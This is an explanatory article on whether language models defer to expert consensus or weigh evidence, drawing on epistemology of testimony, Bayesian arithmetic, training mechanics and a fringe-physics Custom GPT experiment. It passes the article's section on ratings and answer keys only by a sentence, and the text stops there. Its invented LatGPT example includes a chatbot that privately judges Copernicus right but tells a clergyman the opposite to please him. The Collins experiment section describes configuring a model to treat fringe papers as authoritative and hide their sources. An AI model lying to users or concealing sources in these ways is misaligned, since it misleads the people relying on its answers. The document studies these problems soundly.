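# Whether AI systems follow expert consensus or weigh evidence

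## How language models acquire opinions on factual questions

A large language model is a program that learns from an enormous body of writing which piece of text tends to come next, and uses this to produce text piece by piece. When people ask such models whether a drug works or how fast the seas are rising, they mostly get the answer that specialists would give. The model may be repeating what specialists have written, or it may be assessing the evidence that persuaded them. When the specialists are right, both methods lead to the same answer, so the answer alone doesn't show which one the model used.

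*Defining AI Truth-Seeking by What It Is Not*, a research post from the Anthropic AI Safety Fellows program, distinguishes the routes with an invented case. In 1543, Nicolaus Copernicus has just published his book arguing that the Earth travels around the Sun, and a user asks "LatGPT", a chatbot trained on vast amounts of church text, whether he is right. The post describes three possible replies, each preceded by private reasoning. In the dishonest reply, the chatbot reasons that Copernicus is probably correct and that the user, a clergyman, would be angry to hear it, then tells him that heliocentrism is false. In the deferring reply, it reasons that heliocentrism must be false because it contradicts the Pope, and tells the user the same thing. In the evaluating reply, it reasons that astronomical observations are a better guide to the heavens than the Pope is. It finds that Copernicus's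 system fits past data better, and tells the user that Copernicus might be right, depending on how well his system predicts future observations.

The dishonest reply and the deferring reply reach the clergyman as the same three words. Only the reasoning differs.

The real history is more complicated than the story. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nicolaus Copernicus*, the Catholic Church had no official position on the Copernican system even in 1600, and EBSCO's *De Revolutionibus* dates the book's entry on the Index of Prohibited Books to 1616. Much of the early resistance came from astronomers, many of whom adopted Copernicus's mathematics in the decades after the book appeared but rejected his moving Earth. They included Erasmus Reinhold, who computed new planetary tables from the book, and Christoph Clavius, the leading Catholic astronomer of the century. The data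 also favored Copernicus less clearly than the evaluating reply implies, since Reinhold's tables were about as accurate as the older ones they competed with. Copernicus's system was more orderly, because it tied each planet's place in the sequence to the length of its circuit, while Ptolemy's gave the Sun, Mercury and Venus the same annual period. But it conflicted with the physics of the day, which held that heavy things fall because they move naturally toward the center of the universe, and so could not explain why they would fall toward an Earth that was not at the center.

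Weighing evidence means changing a belief by as much as the quality and relevance of the evidence available at the time warrant. A model can do this well and still miss the answer that later generations settle on. For example, an astronomer who weighed the evidence in 1543 could reasonably have stayed undecided about whether the Earth orbits the Sun.

### Honesty, truthfulness and sycophancy

Evidence weighing is closely related to several better-known virtues. *Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021) calls a system honest if it states only what it believes, truthful if it states only, or almost only, what is true, and undeluded if it believes only what is true. By these definitions, the dishonest reply is neither honest nor truthful. The deferring reply is honest, because LatGPT believes that the Earth stands still, but both the belief and the statement are false.

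Whether a chatbot is honest, truthful or undeluded doesn't depend on how it formed its beliefs. If the Pope had happened to be right about the heavens, the chatbot that deferred to him would have been all three without considering a single observation. Truthfulness depends on whether a statement is true, and honesty on whether it matches the chatbot's belief. Weighing evidence happens earlier, when the chatbot forms that belief.

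Training aimed at the later steps can distort that earlier one. Evans and colleagues point out that if training rewards a system both for honesty and for stating some falsehood, the system can get both rewards by believing the falsehood. If developers penalized LatGPT for lying and also for contradicting the Church, it might drift from the dishonest reply to the deferring one, and a check on honesty alone would count this as an improvement. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) calls a system dishonest if it states what it "believes" to be false, and incompetent if it states a falsehood it assesses as true. The deferring reply is fairly classed as incompetent, but that label doesn't distinguish excessive trust in authority from a careless calculation. The same document acknowledges that researchers have no working definition of honesty for a system when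 they cannot tell what it assesses as true, a problem the 1543 story avoids by showing the chatbot's thoughts.

People most often confuse deference with sycophancy. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) gives the popular definition of sycophancy as a model's tendency to favor answers that match the user's beliefs over truthful ones. Li, Barry and colleagues (2026), in *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy*, find this too loose and require three things: the user gives some cue to a belief or preference, the response shifts toward the cue, and the shift makes the response less grounded in truth and evidence. The dishonest reply plausibly meets all three conditions, if the clergyman's office counts as an implicit cue. The deferring reply does not meet the first, because the Pope is not in the conversation and LatGPT would give the same answer to a clergyman, a sailor or Copernicus.

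Deference is adopting a position because experts, authorities or a majority hold it, without assessing their grounds. Sycophancy is shifting toward what the user seems to want. Usage varies, however. *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (2026) uses "deference" for yielding to the user, which it classes as substantive sycophancy. It separates this from social sycophancy, which consists of praise and validation and need not change the model's judgment. *Who Do LLMs Trust?* (2026) borrows a similar distinction from social psychology, between informational influence, where a person treats the views of others as evidence about the world, and normative influence, where a person feels pressure to agree. Deference is most sensible when the influence is informational.

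Deference to expertise is hard to distinguish from sycophancy when the user is the expert. Li and colleagues list citing an authority and presenting oneself as an expert among the cues that can trigger sycophancy. If a user introduces himself as a professor of astronomy and the model adopts his view, the reason may be that professors of astronomy are usually right about astronomy, or that this professor is the user. Distinguishing these explanations would require attributing the same view to someone with the same credentials who is not in the conversation. A user who brings new observations is a different case, because Li and colleagues count a change of answer in response to new evidence as proper updating.

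A model that reasons at length before answering forms much of its belief while it reasons, as *Defining AI Truth-Seeking by What It Is Not* observes. If that reasoning leans toward the user's view, the model may never arrive at the right answer. This differs from the usual picture of sycophancy, in which the model holds the right answer and withholds it. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) builds the usual picture into its method by studying only questions that the model answers correctly under a neutral prompt.

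### What training puts into a model

LatGPT got its opinions from church text, and real models get theirs similarly, in stages. A model is a network of simple processing units, and the strength of each connection between them is a number called a weight. In pretraining, developers run a huge amount of text through the network. At each point the network assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or fragment of a word), and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make the token that actually came next slightly more probable. For GPT-6 Astra, a model that went on sale in the European Union in September 2026, OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports more than 10 trillion tokens of text. The websites that OpenAI's crawler drew on most include research and patent repositories, government and legal resources, and community sites. The training text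 includes expert opinion, along with a great deal of inexpert opinion and text that other models generated.

Language models are pretrained to predict text, which contains both conclusions and the reasoning behind them, and a model can learn both. A model trained on many statements that the Earth orbits the Sun will learn to complete that sentence, whether or not it has learned anything about stellar parallax, which is evidence for the claim. Its training text also includes textbooks that derive the conclusion, and it can predict the next line of a derivation more easily if it has learned how derivations work.

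The result of pretraining is a base model, which continues text but does not reliably answer questions. Post-training turns it into an assistant. Developers usually begin with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns from examples of good responses, and go on to reinforcement learning, which works by trial and reward. Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, break the reinforcement step down as follows: the model samples several responses to a prompt, each response receives a score, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring responses more likely. In the common version the quantity to maximize is the average, over prompts and responses, of

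reward ÷ *c* − *D*

Here *D* (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far the model's response probabilities have moved from those of the starting model, and the constant *c* sets how much reward is needed to offset a given amount of movement. The penalty keeps the model's language from degenerating, but it also means that reinforcement learning mostly redistributes probability among responses the model could already produce. If the reward is pass or fail, training cannot reinforce a response that the model never samples. An opinion that pretraining left at almost zero probability is therefore hard to introduce at this stage, unless the scoring gives partial credit for steps toward it.

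A model's factual opinions depend a good deal on where its reward comes from. One source is human judgment. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes reinforcement learning from human feedback as rewarding outputs that match human preferences and penalizing those that do not. People compare responses, a second network called a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the reward model then scores new responses in bulk. Anthropic, for instance, hires workers through data platforms for what it calls preference selection. A rater who cannot check an astronomical claim has to judge it by how plausible it seems, which will often depend on how well it fits what the rater has heard from experts.

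The alternative is to have a program check the response and assign the reward. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a book of practical lessons on reinforcement learning, gives the typical checks: whether the mathematical answer matches, whether the software passes its tests, and whether a given fact appears in the response. In one problem that Clay and colleagues use, the model must find how many pairs of whole numbers between −100 and 100 satisfy 12*x*² − *xy* − 6*y*² = 0. The reward is 1 if the model's final answer is 117 and 0 otherwise. It doesn't depend on anyone's opinion, so a model that answered 117 would receive it even if every mathematician disagreed.

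Few contested factual questions have answers that can be verified by calculation, as in arithmetic. A program can check whether a response contains the fact listed in an answer key, but a person has to write the key, and on a question about diet or monetary policy that person most likely wrote down what specialists think. The check is still mechanical, but it rewards the model for agreeing with experts.

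Reinforcement learning on checkable answers has also produced models that write a chain of thought, a series of intermediate steps, before they answer. This is the private reasoning in the LatGPT story, and it lets a model compare considerations instead of stating its first association.

A model's parametric belief is what it asserts from its weights alone, with no documents supplied. "Belief" here means only the answer the model gives to a bare question. Parametric beliefs reflect training text that ends at some date; Anthropic, for example, gives May 2026 as the knowledge cutoff of its Claude Opus 5. If a user pastes in a study or a search tool fetches one, the model's answer may change for that conversation, but its weights do not. The documents can conflict with the model's parametric beliefs, as they would if someone gave LatGPT a table of planetary positions. *Defining AI Truth-Seeking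 by What It Is Not* defines truth-seeking as a model's ability to challenge its own parametric beliefs through reasoning, and goes on to measure and train parts of that ability. By the post's own account, the definition leaves open when a model should challenge them, though challenging every belief would be no better than challenging none.

### Expert consensus and the strength of evidence

Expert consensus is the position that most qualified specialists on a question hold at a given time. The word "qualified" matters in the LatGPT story because the Pope was an authority but not an astronomer. The phrase "at a given time" matters because a training corpus contains the consensus of many decades, and a model has to infer from context which one is current. Consensus also differs from the evidence for it. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) uses a distinction from the psychology of testimony between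 vigilance about the source (who is speaking), which is all a deferring reader needs, and vigilance about the content (whether what they say is coherent).

Judging content means asking how likely the same result would be if the claim were false. Study design affects this most. If a survey finds that coffee drinkers have more heart attacks, the cause may be coffee, or it may be that coffee drinkers smoke more. A trial that randomly assigns people to drink coffee or abstain removes the second explanation. Small samples can produce striking results by chance, and halving the random error takes four times as many participants. Ten articles that rest on one dataset are closer to one piece of evidence than to ten. Copernicus relied heavily on Ptolemy's observations, so where their systems agreed about the past, the agreement did not independently confirm either one. Conflicts of interest are harder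 to spot, because a company that tests its own product can run several analyses and publish only the most favorable result, which may itself be accurate.

Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability, turns that question into arithmetic. In its odds form it reads:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds on a claim before the evidence arrives, and the posterior odds are the odds afterward. The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. For example, a new drug with a 20% chance of working has prior odds of 1 to 4. A large randomized trial then shows a benefit. If such a trial would show a benefit 80% of the time for a drug that works and 5% of the time for one that doesn't, the likelihood ratio is 80 ÷ 5 = 16. Multiplying the prior odds by 16 gives posterior odds of 16 to 4, or an 80% chance that the drug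 works. If the result came instead from a small trial that the manufacturer ran and analyzed, the chance of showing a benefit might still be 80% for a drug that works but 40% for one that doesn't. The ratio would then be only 80 ÷ 40 = 2, the odds would become 2 to 4, and the chance would rise to about 33%. A press release that repeats the large trial's result has a ratio close to 1 for anyone who has already read the trial, so it should barely change that reader's estimate.

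Reinhold's tables are a similar case. They drew on Copernicus's models and predicted a conjunction of Jupiter and Saturn in 1563 better than the older tables did, but Reinhold still held that the Earth was at rest. If the calculations work equally well for an astronomer who rejects the moving Earth, their success is a reason to use the tables, but it has a likelihood ratio near 1 on whether the Earth moves.

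A model's stated confidence can be trusted if it is well calibrated, meaning that the confidence matches how often its claims turn out to be true. For example, about 80% of the claims to which a well-calibrated model gives 80% confidence are true. Calibration can only be measured across many answers, and it does not prove that the model weighed any evidence. A model could be perfectly calibrated without assessing a single study if it always repeated the expert consensus and gave as its confidence the rate at which consensus in that field has held up.

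## When following expert consensus is rational

A model that always repeats the expert consensus may be doing what a sensible person would do. Most people who believe that the Earth is billions of years old have never dated a rock, and they are reasonable to believe it anyway. The argument for deference has three premises and a conclusion:

1. On a specialist question, experts hold more of the evidence than an outsider does.
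2. Experts judge that evidence better than an outsider would.
3. An outsider's own assessment therefore adds more error than information.
4. So the outsider does best to adopt the experts' view.

Philosophers developed this argument for human laypeople, who have little time or training. A language model has processed far more specialist literature than any layperson, so some of the argument's premises may not hold for it.

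### The limits of thinking for oneself

Hardwig (1985) begins *Epistemic Dependence* with a list of things he believes without having the evidence for them, including that smoking causes lung cancer and that his car stalls because the carburetor needs rebuilding. He could imagine collecting the evidence for any one of these beliefs, but not for all of them, because there is too much of it and much of it takes years of training to obtain.

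On Hardwig's account, a layperson can rationally believe a claim if they have good reasons to think that an expert has good reasons to believe it. The layperson's reasons are about the expert, for example that the expert has carried out a long and systematic inquiry. The layperson may be unable to repeat the inquiry, judge its quality or even understand its results. Hardwig, who struggled with freshman calculus, doubts that he could ever possess the evidence for relativity, but he thinks his own belief in it is rational.

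Experts depend on one another in the same way. Hardwig describes a 1983 particle-physics paper with 99 authors. Building the equipment took about 50 person-years and collecting the data took about 50 more. The physicists then measured some 300,000 events to find 47 of the kind they wanted. Many of the authors would not have known how a given number in the paper was produced. So the community as a whole holds more evidence than the outsider, but each specialist holds only a small part of it and takes the rest on trust.

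Hardwig argues that a layperson may raise an objection, but only someone with the expert's training can tell whether it is a good one. The layperson may therefore have to accept that the objection fails even though it still seems convincing. On this view, even a patient who reads up on an illness before diagnosing himself is making a mistake. Hardwig allows exceptions where the layperson can show that the expert has a stake in the answer, is lying or is giving in to pressure from colleagues. Where the experts are divided, he recommends suspending judgment if possible. He also grants that the best experts of the day may be wrong.

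Hardwig does not count an expert's opinion as evidence for the claim itself, because the case for the claim gets no stronger when a layperson learns that the expert has evidence for it. That is true for someone who already has the expert's evidence. For a layperson who doesn't, the opinion has a likelihood ratio like any other observation, so the layperson can calculate how far to defer.

### Replacing one's own reasons or adding to them

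Philosophers disagree about what an outsider should do with their own thoughts on a question. Linda Zagzebski thinks the outsider should stop using them. According to *Epistemic Authority*, a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews of her book of that name, she defines an authority as someone whom a conscientious person would let "stand in for" her in seeking the truth on some subject. Once that person learns what the authority believes, this fact "replaces my other reasons" for or against the claim. Thomas Grundmann holds a similar view. *Epistemic interdependence or epistemic hierarchy* (2023) quotes and criticizes a passage in which he writes that the layperson's own reasoning on the matter "is to be bracketed".

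The alternative is to weigh the authority's opinion alongside one's other reasons. Suppose that an authority is right about 80% of the yes-or-no questions in some field and an outsider about 60%, that their errors are independent, and that "yes" and "no" are equally likely beforehand. An outsider who always adopts the authority's answer is right 80% of the time. The two disagree on 44% of the questions, and the authority is right in 73% of those disagreements. If the outsider keeps their own answer in half of the disagreements, chosen at random, their accuracy falls to 70%, which illustrates the error described in the third premise.

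An outsider who combines the two opinions correctly sides with the authority every time, but uses their own opinion to judge how likely each answer is to be right. The authority is right 80% of the time, so its opinion has a likelihood ratio of 80 ÷ 20 = 4. The outsider is right 60% of the time, which gives a ratio of 60 ÷ 40 = 1.5. When they agree, the odds that they are right are 4 × 1.5 = 6 to 1, or 86%. When they disagree, the odds that the authority is right are 4 ÷ 1.5, about 2.7 to 1, or 73%. Someone who discarded their own opinion would also be right 80% of the time overall, but would give every answer the same 80% chance of being right.

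This advantage requires the outsider's reasons to be at least partly independent of the authority's, because a reason that both took from the same textbook would be counted twice. The outsider must also know their own reliability. Someone who is right 60% of the time but thinks they are right 90% of the time will give their own opinion a ratio of 9, overrule the authority in every disagreement and end up right 60% of the time. Replacement is a much better policy for such a person. The choice between the two views therefore depends largely on how well people can judge their own competence.

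The philosophical debate has moved toward similar compromises. Jäger (2022), in *Epistemic Authority*, surveys both camps and sides with the critics of replacement. His earlier article, *Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding* (2016), argues that replacement is most clearly wrong when the layperson already agreed with the authority, because the layperson must then give up reasons that supported the right answer. *To preempt or not to preempt* rejects both "always replace" and "always add" as general policies. Keren, in *Zagzebski on Authority and Preemption in the Domain of Belief*, keeps replacement but rejects Zagzebski's defense of it, which borrows from a theory of political authority. *Making sense of epistemic authority* (2025) examines what duties people still have toward those who know more if replacement fails.

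Even the strict view requires laypeople to use some judgment. Zagzebski considers a doctor whose advice has always been sound but who then prescribes 4,000 pills a day. In that case, the patient should stop treating the doctor as an authority. According to Jäger, Grundmann would let laypeople reject an authority's claim if other authorities disagree, if the reasoning contains a logical mistake, or if the claim has false implications for another field.

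### When agreement is strong evidence

Any single expert can be mistaken, so the case for deference usually relies on many experts agreeing. The Condorcet jury theorem, published by the Marquis de Condorcet in 1785, explains why agreement can be informative. It assumes that a group votes on a yes-or-no question, that each member has the same chance *p* of being right, and that the votes are independent (given the true answer, knowing one member's vote is no help in guessing another's). If *p* is above one half, the majority is more likely to be right than a single member, and its chance of being right approaches certainty as the group grows. With members who are right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 75% of the time in a group of 11 and about 98% of the time in a group of 101. If *p* is below one half, larger groups do worse. When members are right 40% of the time, the majority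 in a group of 11 is right only about 25% of the time.

Unanimity is stronger evidence than a bare majority. Suppose ten experts, each right 80% of the time, all say that a new drug works. Each opinion has a likelihood ratio of 4. If the opinions are independent, the ratios multiply to 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576. A drug that started with a 20% chance of working, or odds of 1 to 4, would end with odds of 262,144 to 1.

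Now suppose only one of the ten examined the trials and wrote a review, and the other nine repeat its conclusion. They would have repeated it whether it was right or wrong, so each of their opinions has a ratio of 1. The ten opinions together have a ratio of 4, which raises the drug's chance of working from 20% to 50%.

Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, proves the general point. For two experts X and Y who both believe a claim, the combined likelihood ratio is the ratio for X alone multiplied by

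P(Y believes it, given that X does and it is true) ÷ P(Y believes it, given that X does and it is false)

This factor measures how much Y's agreement adds. If Y is just as likely to follow X into error as into truth, the factor is 1 and Y adds nothing, even if Y follows X only 40% of the time. Goldman calls such a person a non-discriminating reflector. Y's agreement can still add evidence when Y has read X's reasoning. If Y checks that reasoning for flaws and would endorse it 90% of the time when the claim is true but only 30% of the time when it is false, Y's agreement multiplies the odds by 3.

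Outsiders rarely know how much experts have copied one another, and even a small chance of copying makes their agreement much weaker evidence. Suppose there is a 99% chance that the ten experts are independent and a 1% chance that they are all repeating one review. The likelihood ratio of their unanimity then falls from about a million to about 57. Ten independent experts would all be wrong about once in ten million times, but ten experts repeating one review are all wrong whenever the review is, which is 20% of the time. Nearly all the risk of a unanimous error therefore comes from the 1% chance of copying. If that chance is 10%, the ratio falls below 9.

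By the same reasoning, a minority can outweigh a majority. Three independent dissenters who are each right 80% of the time have a combined ratio of 64, while a hundred people who repeat one source have a ratio of 4. In Goldman's example, he assumes that creationists depend more on the leaders of their movement than evolutionary biologists do on theirs, so creationism would not become more credible if creationists outnumbered the biologists.

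*When experts disagree* (2006) argues that dependent agreement is sometimes informative, and that Goldman's proof to the contrary relies on an illegitimate assumption. Followers' agreement can be evidence if they are good at choosing whom to follow. If nine physicists who know their field all decide to believe a colleague's claim, an outsider learns that the colleague is probably reliable, even though none of the nine has checked the claim.

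### When a consensus indicates knowledge

Independence is also an awkward standard for science, where people work together. Miller, in *When is consensus knowledge based?*, objects that researchers often reach sounder conclusions by criticizing one another and dividing up the work, though both practices make their opinions dependent. Goldman's formula can accommodate the critic, as the case of Y shows. It fits less well with a large project like the 1983 physics experiment, where researchers relied on one another's results and together reached a better conclusion than any of them could have alone.

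Miller proposes asking what best explains the consensus. If the best explanation is that the experts know something, an outsider may infer that they are probably right, but not if luck, a shared prejudice or a common interest explains the consensus equally well. In his account, knowledge is the best explanation when three conditions hold together, each a matter of degree.

The experts must share standards of evidence and basic assumptions, so that they are agreeing about the same thing. Miller's counterexample is a 1994 United Nations statement on population, whose supporters could each interpret phrases such as "family planning" differently. The consensus must also rest on varied lines of evidence that all seem to support the same conclusion, with no contrary evidence ignored or suppressed. Finally, the people who agree must differ in background and interests. Miller imagines a consensus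 that passive smoking does not cause lung cancer, supported by both population studies and chemical analyses. An outsider who then learned that tobacco companies had funded all the studies should stop trusting the consensus, however varied the evidence looked.

Experts can also present a stronger consensus than they have. In 1956 leading American geneticists signed a National Academy of Sciences report on atomic radiation that concealed major disagreements among them about what doses were safe. They feared that physicists would otherwise take over the subject, and they thought the public could not cope with scientific uncertainty.

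Experts can also be wrong together without copying one another. For about thirty years from the mid-1950s, medical researchers agreed that excess stomach acid caused peptic ulcers, when the cause was bacteria. Miller finds several separate reasons why the mistake lasted. A prominent scientist had apparently refuted the bacterial theory in 1954. Accepted physiology suggested that bacteria could not live in stomach acid. Drug companies were selling antacids that patients had to keep taking, and had little interest in a disease that one course of antibiotics would cure. To make the case for the bacterial theory, Barry Marshall infected himself in 1984 and cured himself with antibiotics. He and Robin Warren won the Nobel Prize in 2005. In Condorcet's terms, *p* was below one half on this question for most of the profession, so asking more of them would have made the wrong answer look more certain.

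An outsider applying Miller's conditions would have to find out how varied the evidence is, whether anyone has suppressed contrary results, and who paid for the research. This is easier than reanalyzing the trials, but it is still a way of weighing evidence.

### Whether the argument holds for a language model

Hardwig's main reason for deferring is that life is too short to gather the evidence. This hardly applies to a model trained on trillions of tokens, which include more research papers than any specialist could read. But a paper only summarizes the evidence. The 99 physicists' article was three and a half pages long and did not include the pictures they measured. A model also lacks unpublished results and much of what specialists tell one another in conversation, and it does not retain everything it trained on. It probably has more of the published evidence than any one expert, but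 less of the unpublished evidence.

Whether a model judges that evidence as well as experts do is a separate question. Goldman distinguishes the primary questions of a field, such as whether a drug works, from secondary questions about what evidence exists and what prominent researchers think of it. Someone who has mastered only the secondary questions is an expert in a weak sense and can be largely wrong about the primary ones. A model that knows the literature thoroughly and can say who holds which view and why might be an expert only in this weak sense. Only experiments can show how well models assess the evidence themselves.

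The third premise is that an outsider's assessment adds more error than information. Whether this is true of a model depends on the same two conditions as for a person. A model that overrates its own judgment will overrule experts who are right. Models also learn from what experts write, so they can pick up the same errors, and their assessments are not independent of the experts'.

Someone who has heard ten experts and then asks a model that defers to them learns nothing new about the question, because by Goldman's formula the model's agreement multiplies the odds by 1. If the model examines the reasoning and would have objected to a bad argument, its agreement adds some evidence. A deferring model can still be very useful to people who do not know what the experts think, which includes most people asking about an unfamiliar subject.

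### An experiment with fringe physics

In *Large language models eroding science understanding*, Collins, Grote and colleagues (2026) argue that models cannot judge science as scientists do. Harry Collins is a sociologist who has spent decades among gravitational-wave physicists. He and his colleagues observe that scientists dismiss most fringe papers without much thought, using a sense of who is credible that they acquire through years of face-to-face contact with colleagues. Language models have had no such contact. The paper argues that models usually give mainstream answers on technical subjects because mainstream text dominates the internet, and that different text or instructions could change those answers.

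To demonstrate this, the team used GPT-5.1 to build two "Custom GPTs" in November 2025. These are versions of ChatGPT that a user sets up with documents and instructions, without changing the model's weights. One covered the fine-structure constant, a number of about 1/137 that sets the strength of electromagnetism and that no accepted theory predicts. The other covered gravitational waves, ripples in spacetime that physicists first detected in 2015. For each subject, two physics professors on the team picked ten papers from viXra, an online archive of alternative science. The team instructed the model to treat the ten papers as authoritative, not to compare them with mainstream work, and not to give references that would lead back to viXra. The model had no internet access.

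The professors also wrote the questions, five on the fine-structure constant and six on gravitational waves, and marked the answers out of ten for correctness. The unmodified GPT-5.1 scored between 6 and 10, averaging just under 8, and the fringe versions scored between 0 and 2. One question was whether the fine-structure constant can be expressed using the Madelung constant, a number from the physics of crystals. The unmodified model said there was no known relationship and got a 7 and an 8, while the fringe version said yes and got two zeros. When the professors asked whether LIGO, the American gravitational-wave observatory, had detected gravitational waves, the fringe version replied that its signals were genuine but not best understood as curvature of spacetime.

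The fringe answers were fluent, and the authors who were not physicists say they could not have spotted the errors without help. Choosing the papers took about ten hours per subject, and setting up the model would take a few more. So a person who defers to a chatbot may be deferring to whoever configured it, and would have no way of knowing. Hardwig makes an exception for experts who act in bad faith, but a layperson who cannot see who the expert is can hardly apply it.

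The full answers also present rival explanations as if they agreed. The ten papers on the fine-structure constant derive it from, among other things, the packing of spheres, knots in spacetime, the golden ratio and a constant from chaos theory. One arrives at 1/136.85, while the measured value is close to 1/137.036. Most of these explanations must be wrong, yet the fringe version described them as "independent but mutually consistent". By Miller's standards the papers had no consensus, since they shared only the conclusion that the constant has some deeper explanation.

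But the experiment does not show that GPT-5.1 was unable to recognize this. Collins and colleagues compared a model that had both the documents and the instructions with a model that had neither. A physicist who agreed to write a guide to these ten papers under the same instructions would produce something similar, and nobody would conclude that the physicist believed it. Testing whether models lack the judgment to discount fringe work would require supplying the papers without the instructions. A harder test would mix them with mainstream papers on the same subject, remove the names, and ask the model which to believe. If the lack of lived experience is the problem, the marks should fall sharply in those conditions too.

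The unmodified model's answers are some evidence the other way. Mainstream physicists see no link between the fine-structure constant and the Madelung constant, so most of the text that discusses the two together is probably fringe. A model that repeated the most common claims in that text would have said there was a link. GPT-5.1 may have relied on its general knowledge of physics, or it may have learned what fringe physics sounds like. Either would help it discount fringe papers, but wouldn't show that it had checked the derivations.

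Collins and colleagues also report two informal probes that test the models' judgment more directly. In one, they asked a panel of unnamed models whether detectors like LIGO could pick up an unusual "breathing" form of gravitational wave, and got mostly bland descriptions of how such detectors work. In the other, they asked for a journal article announcing that LIGO had detected a black hole of 1,000 solar masses merging with a neutron star of 10. Only one or two of the models pointed out that neutron stars cannot exceed about 2.5 solar masses, and none pointed out that the merger's frequency would be too low for LIGO to detect. These are real failures, but the request for an article encouraged the models to accept the premise, and Collins and colleagues report no comparison with human physicists given the same task.

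Collins's own career complicates the argument. He is not a physicist, but after years of conversation with gravitational-wave researchers, he has twice passed as one in tests where judges tried to tell him apart from real researchers. Because he learned to do this through language, the disagreement is partly about whether the judgments scientists express in conversation also show up enough in their writing, through reviews, citations, rebuttals and silences, for a model to learn them.

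### Choosing whom to trust

Anyone who defers to experts has to choose which people to defer to. Training text is written by specialists, cranks, salespeople and the experts of earlier decades, and a model can defer to the right ones only if it can tell them apart. Goldman lists five kinds of evidence that a layperson can use to choose between rival experts: the arguments they give, how many other experts agree with them, their credentials, their interests and their track records.

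A layperson has to weigh all five kinds of evidence, and some are easier to use than others. On interests, Goldman cites a study of published reports on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the studies sponsored by nonprofits reached unfavorable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. He thinks track records may be the best guide, because laypeople can often check a prediction once its date arrives. Almost nobody in 2000 could tell whether there would be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on April 22, 2130, but anyone there on that day will be able to see whether the astronomers were right. Arguments are harder to use, because a layperson often cannot tell whether the premises are true. Goldman suggests watching whether one side answers the other's objections, but admits that a practiced debater can look better informed than they are.

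*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* describes a choice between assessing the issue and assessing the people who testify about it. It calls the first "extremely unpromising" for novices and casts doubt on whether they can do the second well. If this is right, human laypeople may have no good option when experts conflict. A language model can attempt both, because it has been trained on text that includes the rival experts' arguments as well as information about their reputations.

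Judging a theory by who believes it can give a different answer from judging it by the evidence. In 1984, the acid theory of ulcers had more supporters than the bacterial theory, and they had more prestige and better credentials. An outsider who considered only these facts would have sided with them. The main reason to doubt the acid theory was the evidence Marshall and Warren had found for a bacterial cause.

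## How training on expert opinion shapes answers

Suppose a developer in 1984 could have trained a language model on everything in print about peptic ulcers. (Researchers now build such historical models using only text written before a chosen date.) In most of the 1984 text, writers blamed stomach acid, while Marshall and Warren blamed bacteria in a tiny part of it. The model might have repeated the majority view, depending on how training turns conflicting text into an answer. Pretraining, human ratings and answer keys all tend to favor the accepted view, but through different mechanisms, and this affects which mistakes a model copies and which it corrects.

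### Predicting text that contains errors

In pretraining, the penalty for each token is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave it. Suppose that 60% of the passages that answer some question state an error, 40% state the truth, and nothing in the surrounding text indicates which is coming. If the model gives the error a probability of *q*, its average penalty is

−0.6 ln *q* − 0.4 ln(1 − *q*)

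This comes to 0.98 when *q* is 0.9 and 0.75 when *q* is 0.4, and it is lowest, at 0.67, when *q* is 0.6. The best predictor therefore matches the frequencies in the text and assigns the error a probability of 60%.

A setting called temperature also affects the answers users see. At a temperature of 1, the model picks answers in proportion to their probabilities, so it makes the error 60% of the time. Near 0, it almost always picks the most likely answer, so it makes the error almost every time.

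The surrounding text usually indicates what kind of source a claim comes from. An error might appear in 80% of forum posts on a subject and 5% of textbooks, and a model can learn both frequencies. An assistant that answers like a textbook will then mostly avoid the error. This would not have helped with ulcers in 1984, because textbooks also attributed them to acid.

Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, tested whether next-word prediction favors the truth when correct and wrong answers are equally common. He trained small models from scratch on math problems that each appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. He then measured the probability each model gave to the correct solution, as a share of the total for that solution and every wrong one his error generator could have produced. Frequency matching alone would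 give 50%. When the wrong solutions contained random errors, a model with 86 million weights gave the correct one 59%. When they all applied the same false rule, the share was 49%, and models with up to 3 billion weights did no better.

Random errors are hard to predict from the problem, while a consistent false rule can be as easy to learn as the true one. When Krestnikov made the false rule more common than the true one, the model usually favored it. With 60% of the solutions false, the model gave the false solution the higher probability in 72% of pairs, and with 80% false it did so in 90%. When true and false solutions were equally common, the model somewhat favored the truth over only one false rule, which corrupted just the first multiplication in each problem. Krestnikov has no explanation for this exception. His models are also far smaller than commercial ones. But the acid theory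 resembled his consistent rule more than it resembled random errors, because it explained why antacids relieved pain and fitted what physiologists thought about bacteria.

Errors tend to cluster within documents, which may give models some help in judging reliability. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) examined news articles in which annotators had marked each event as certainly true or certainly false. About 2% of the mentions were certainly false, and two mentions from the same article were both false about twice as often as expected by chance. A model can therefore predict text better if it tracks whether a document has been reliable so far. The measure is rough because a "false" label can also mark an event that the article says did not happen. Tracking reliability is also mostly a way of judging sources, so it helps little when the most reliable sources share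 a mistake.

The best-known test of whether models copy errors from their training text is TruthfulQA, which Lin, Hilton and Evans published in 2021. It consists of questions that many people answer wrongly because of common misconceptions, and the models of the time often gave the same wrong answers. This is much less common now. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) observe in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that base models still replicate errors in their training text, but that post-training reduces common misconceptions and conspiracy theories.

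A good score on TruthfulQA shows that a model chooses the reference answer over the popular one. For example, many people think cracking your knuckles causes arthritis, but doctors generally say it doesn't. A model could answer correctly because it has compared studies of people who crack their knuckles with studies of people who don't, or because it has learned to agree with doctors. Telling these apart requires a question on which the consensus answer and the best-supported answer differ.

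### Ratings and answer keys

Because raters often go by how plausible a claim seems, their ratings correct misconceptions that they have outgrown and reinforce those they still hold.

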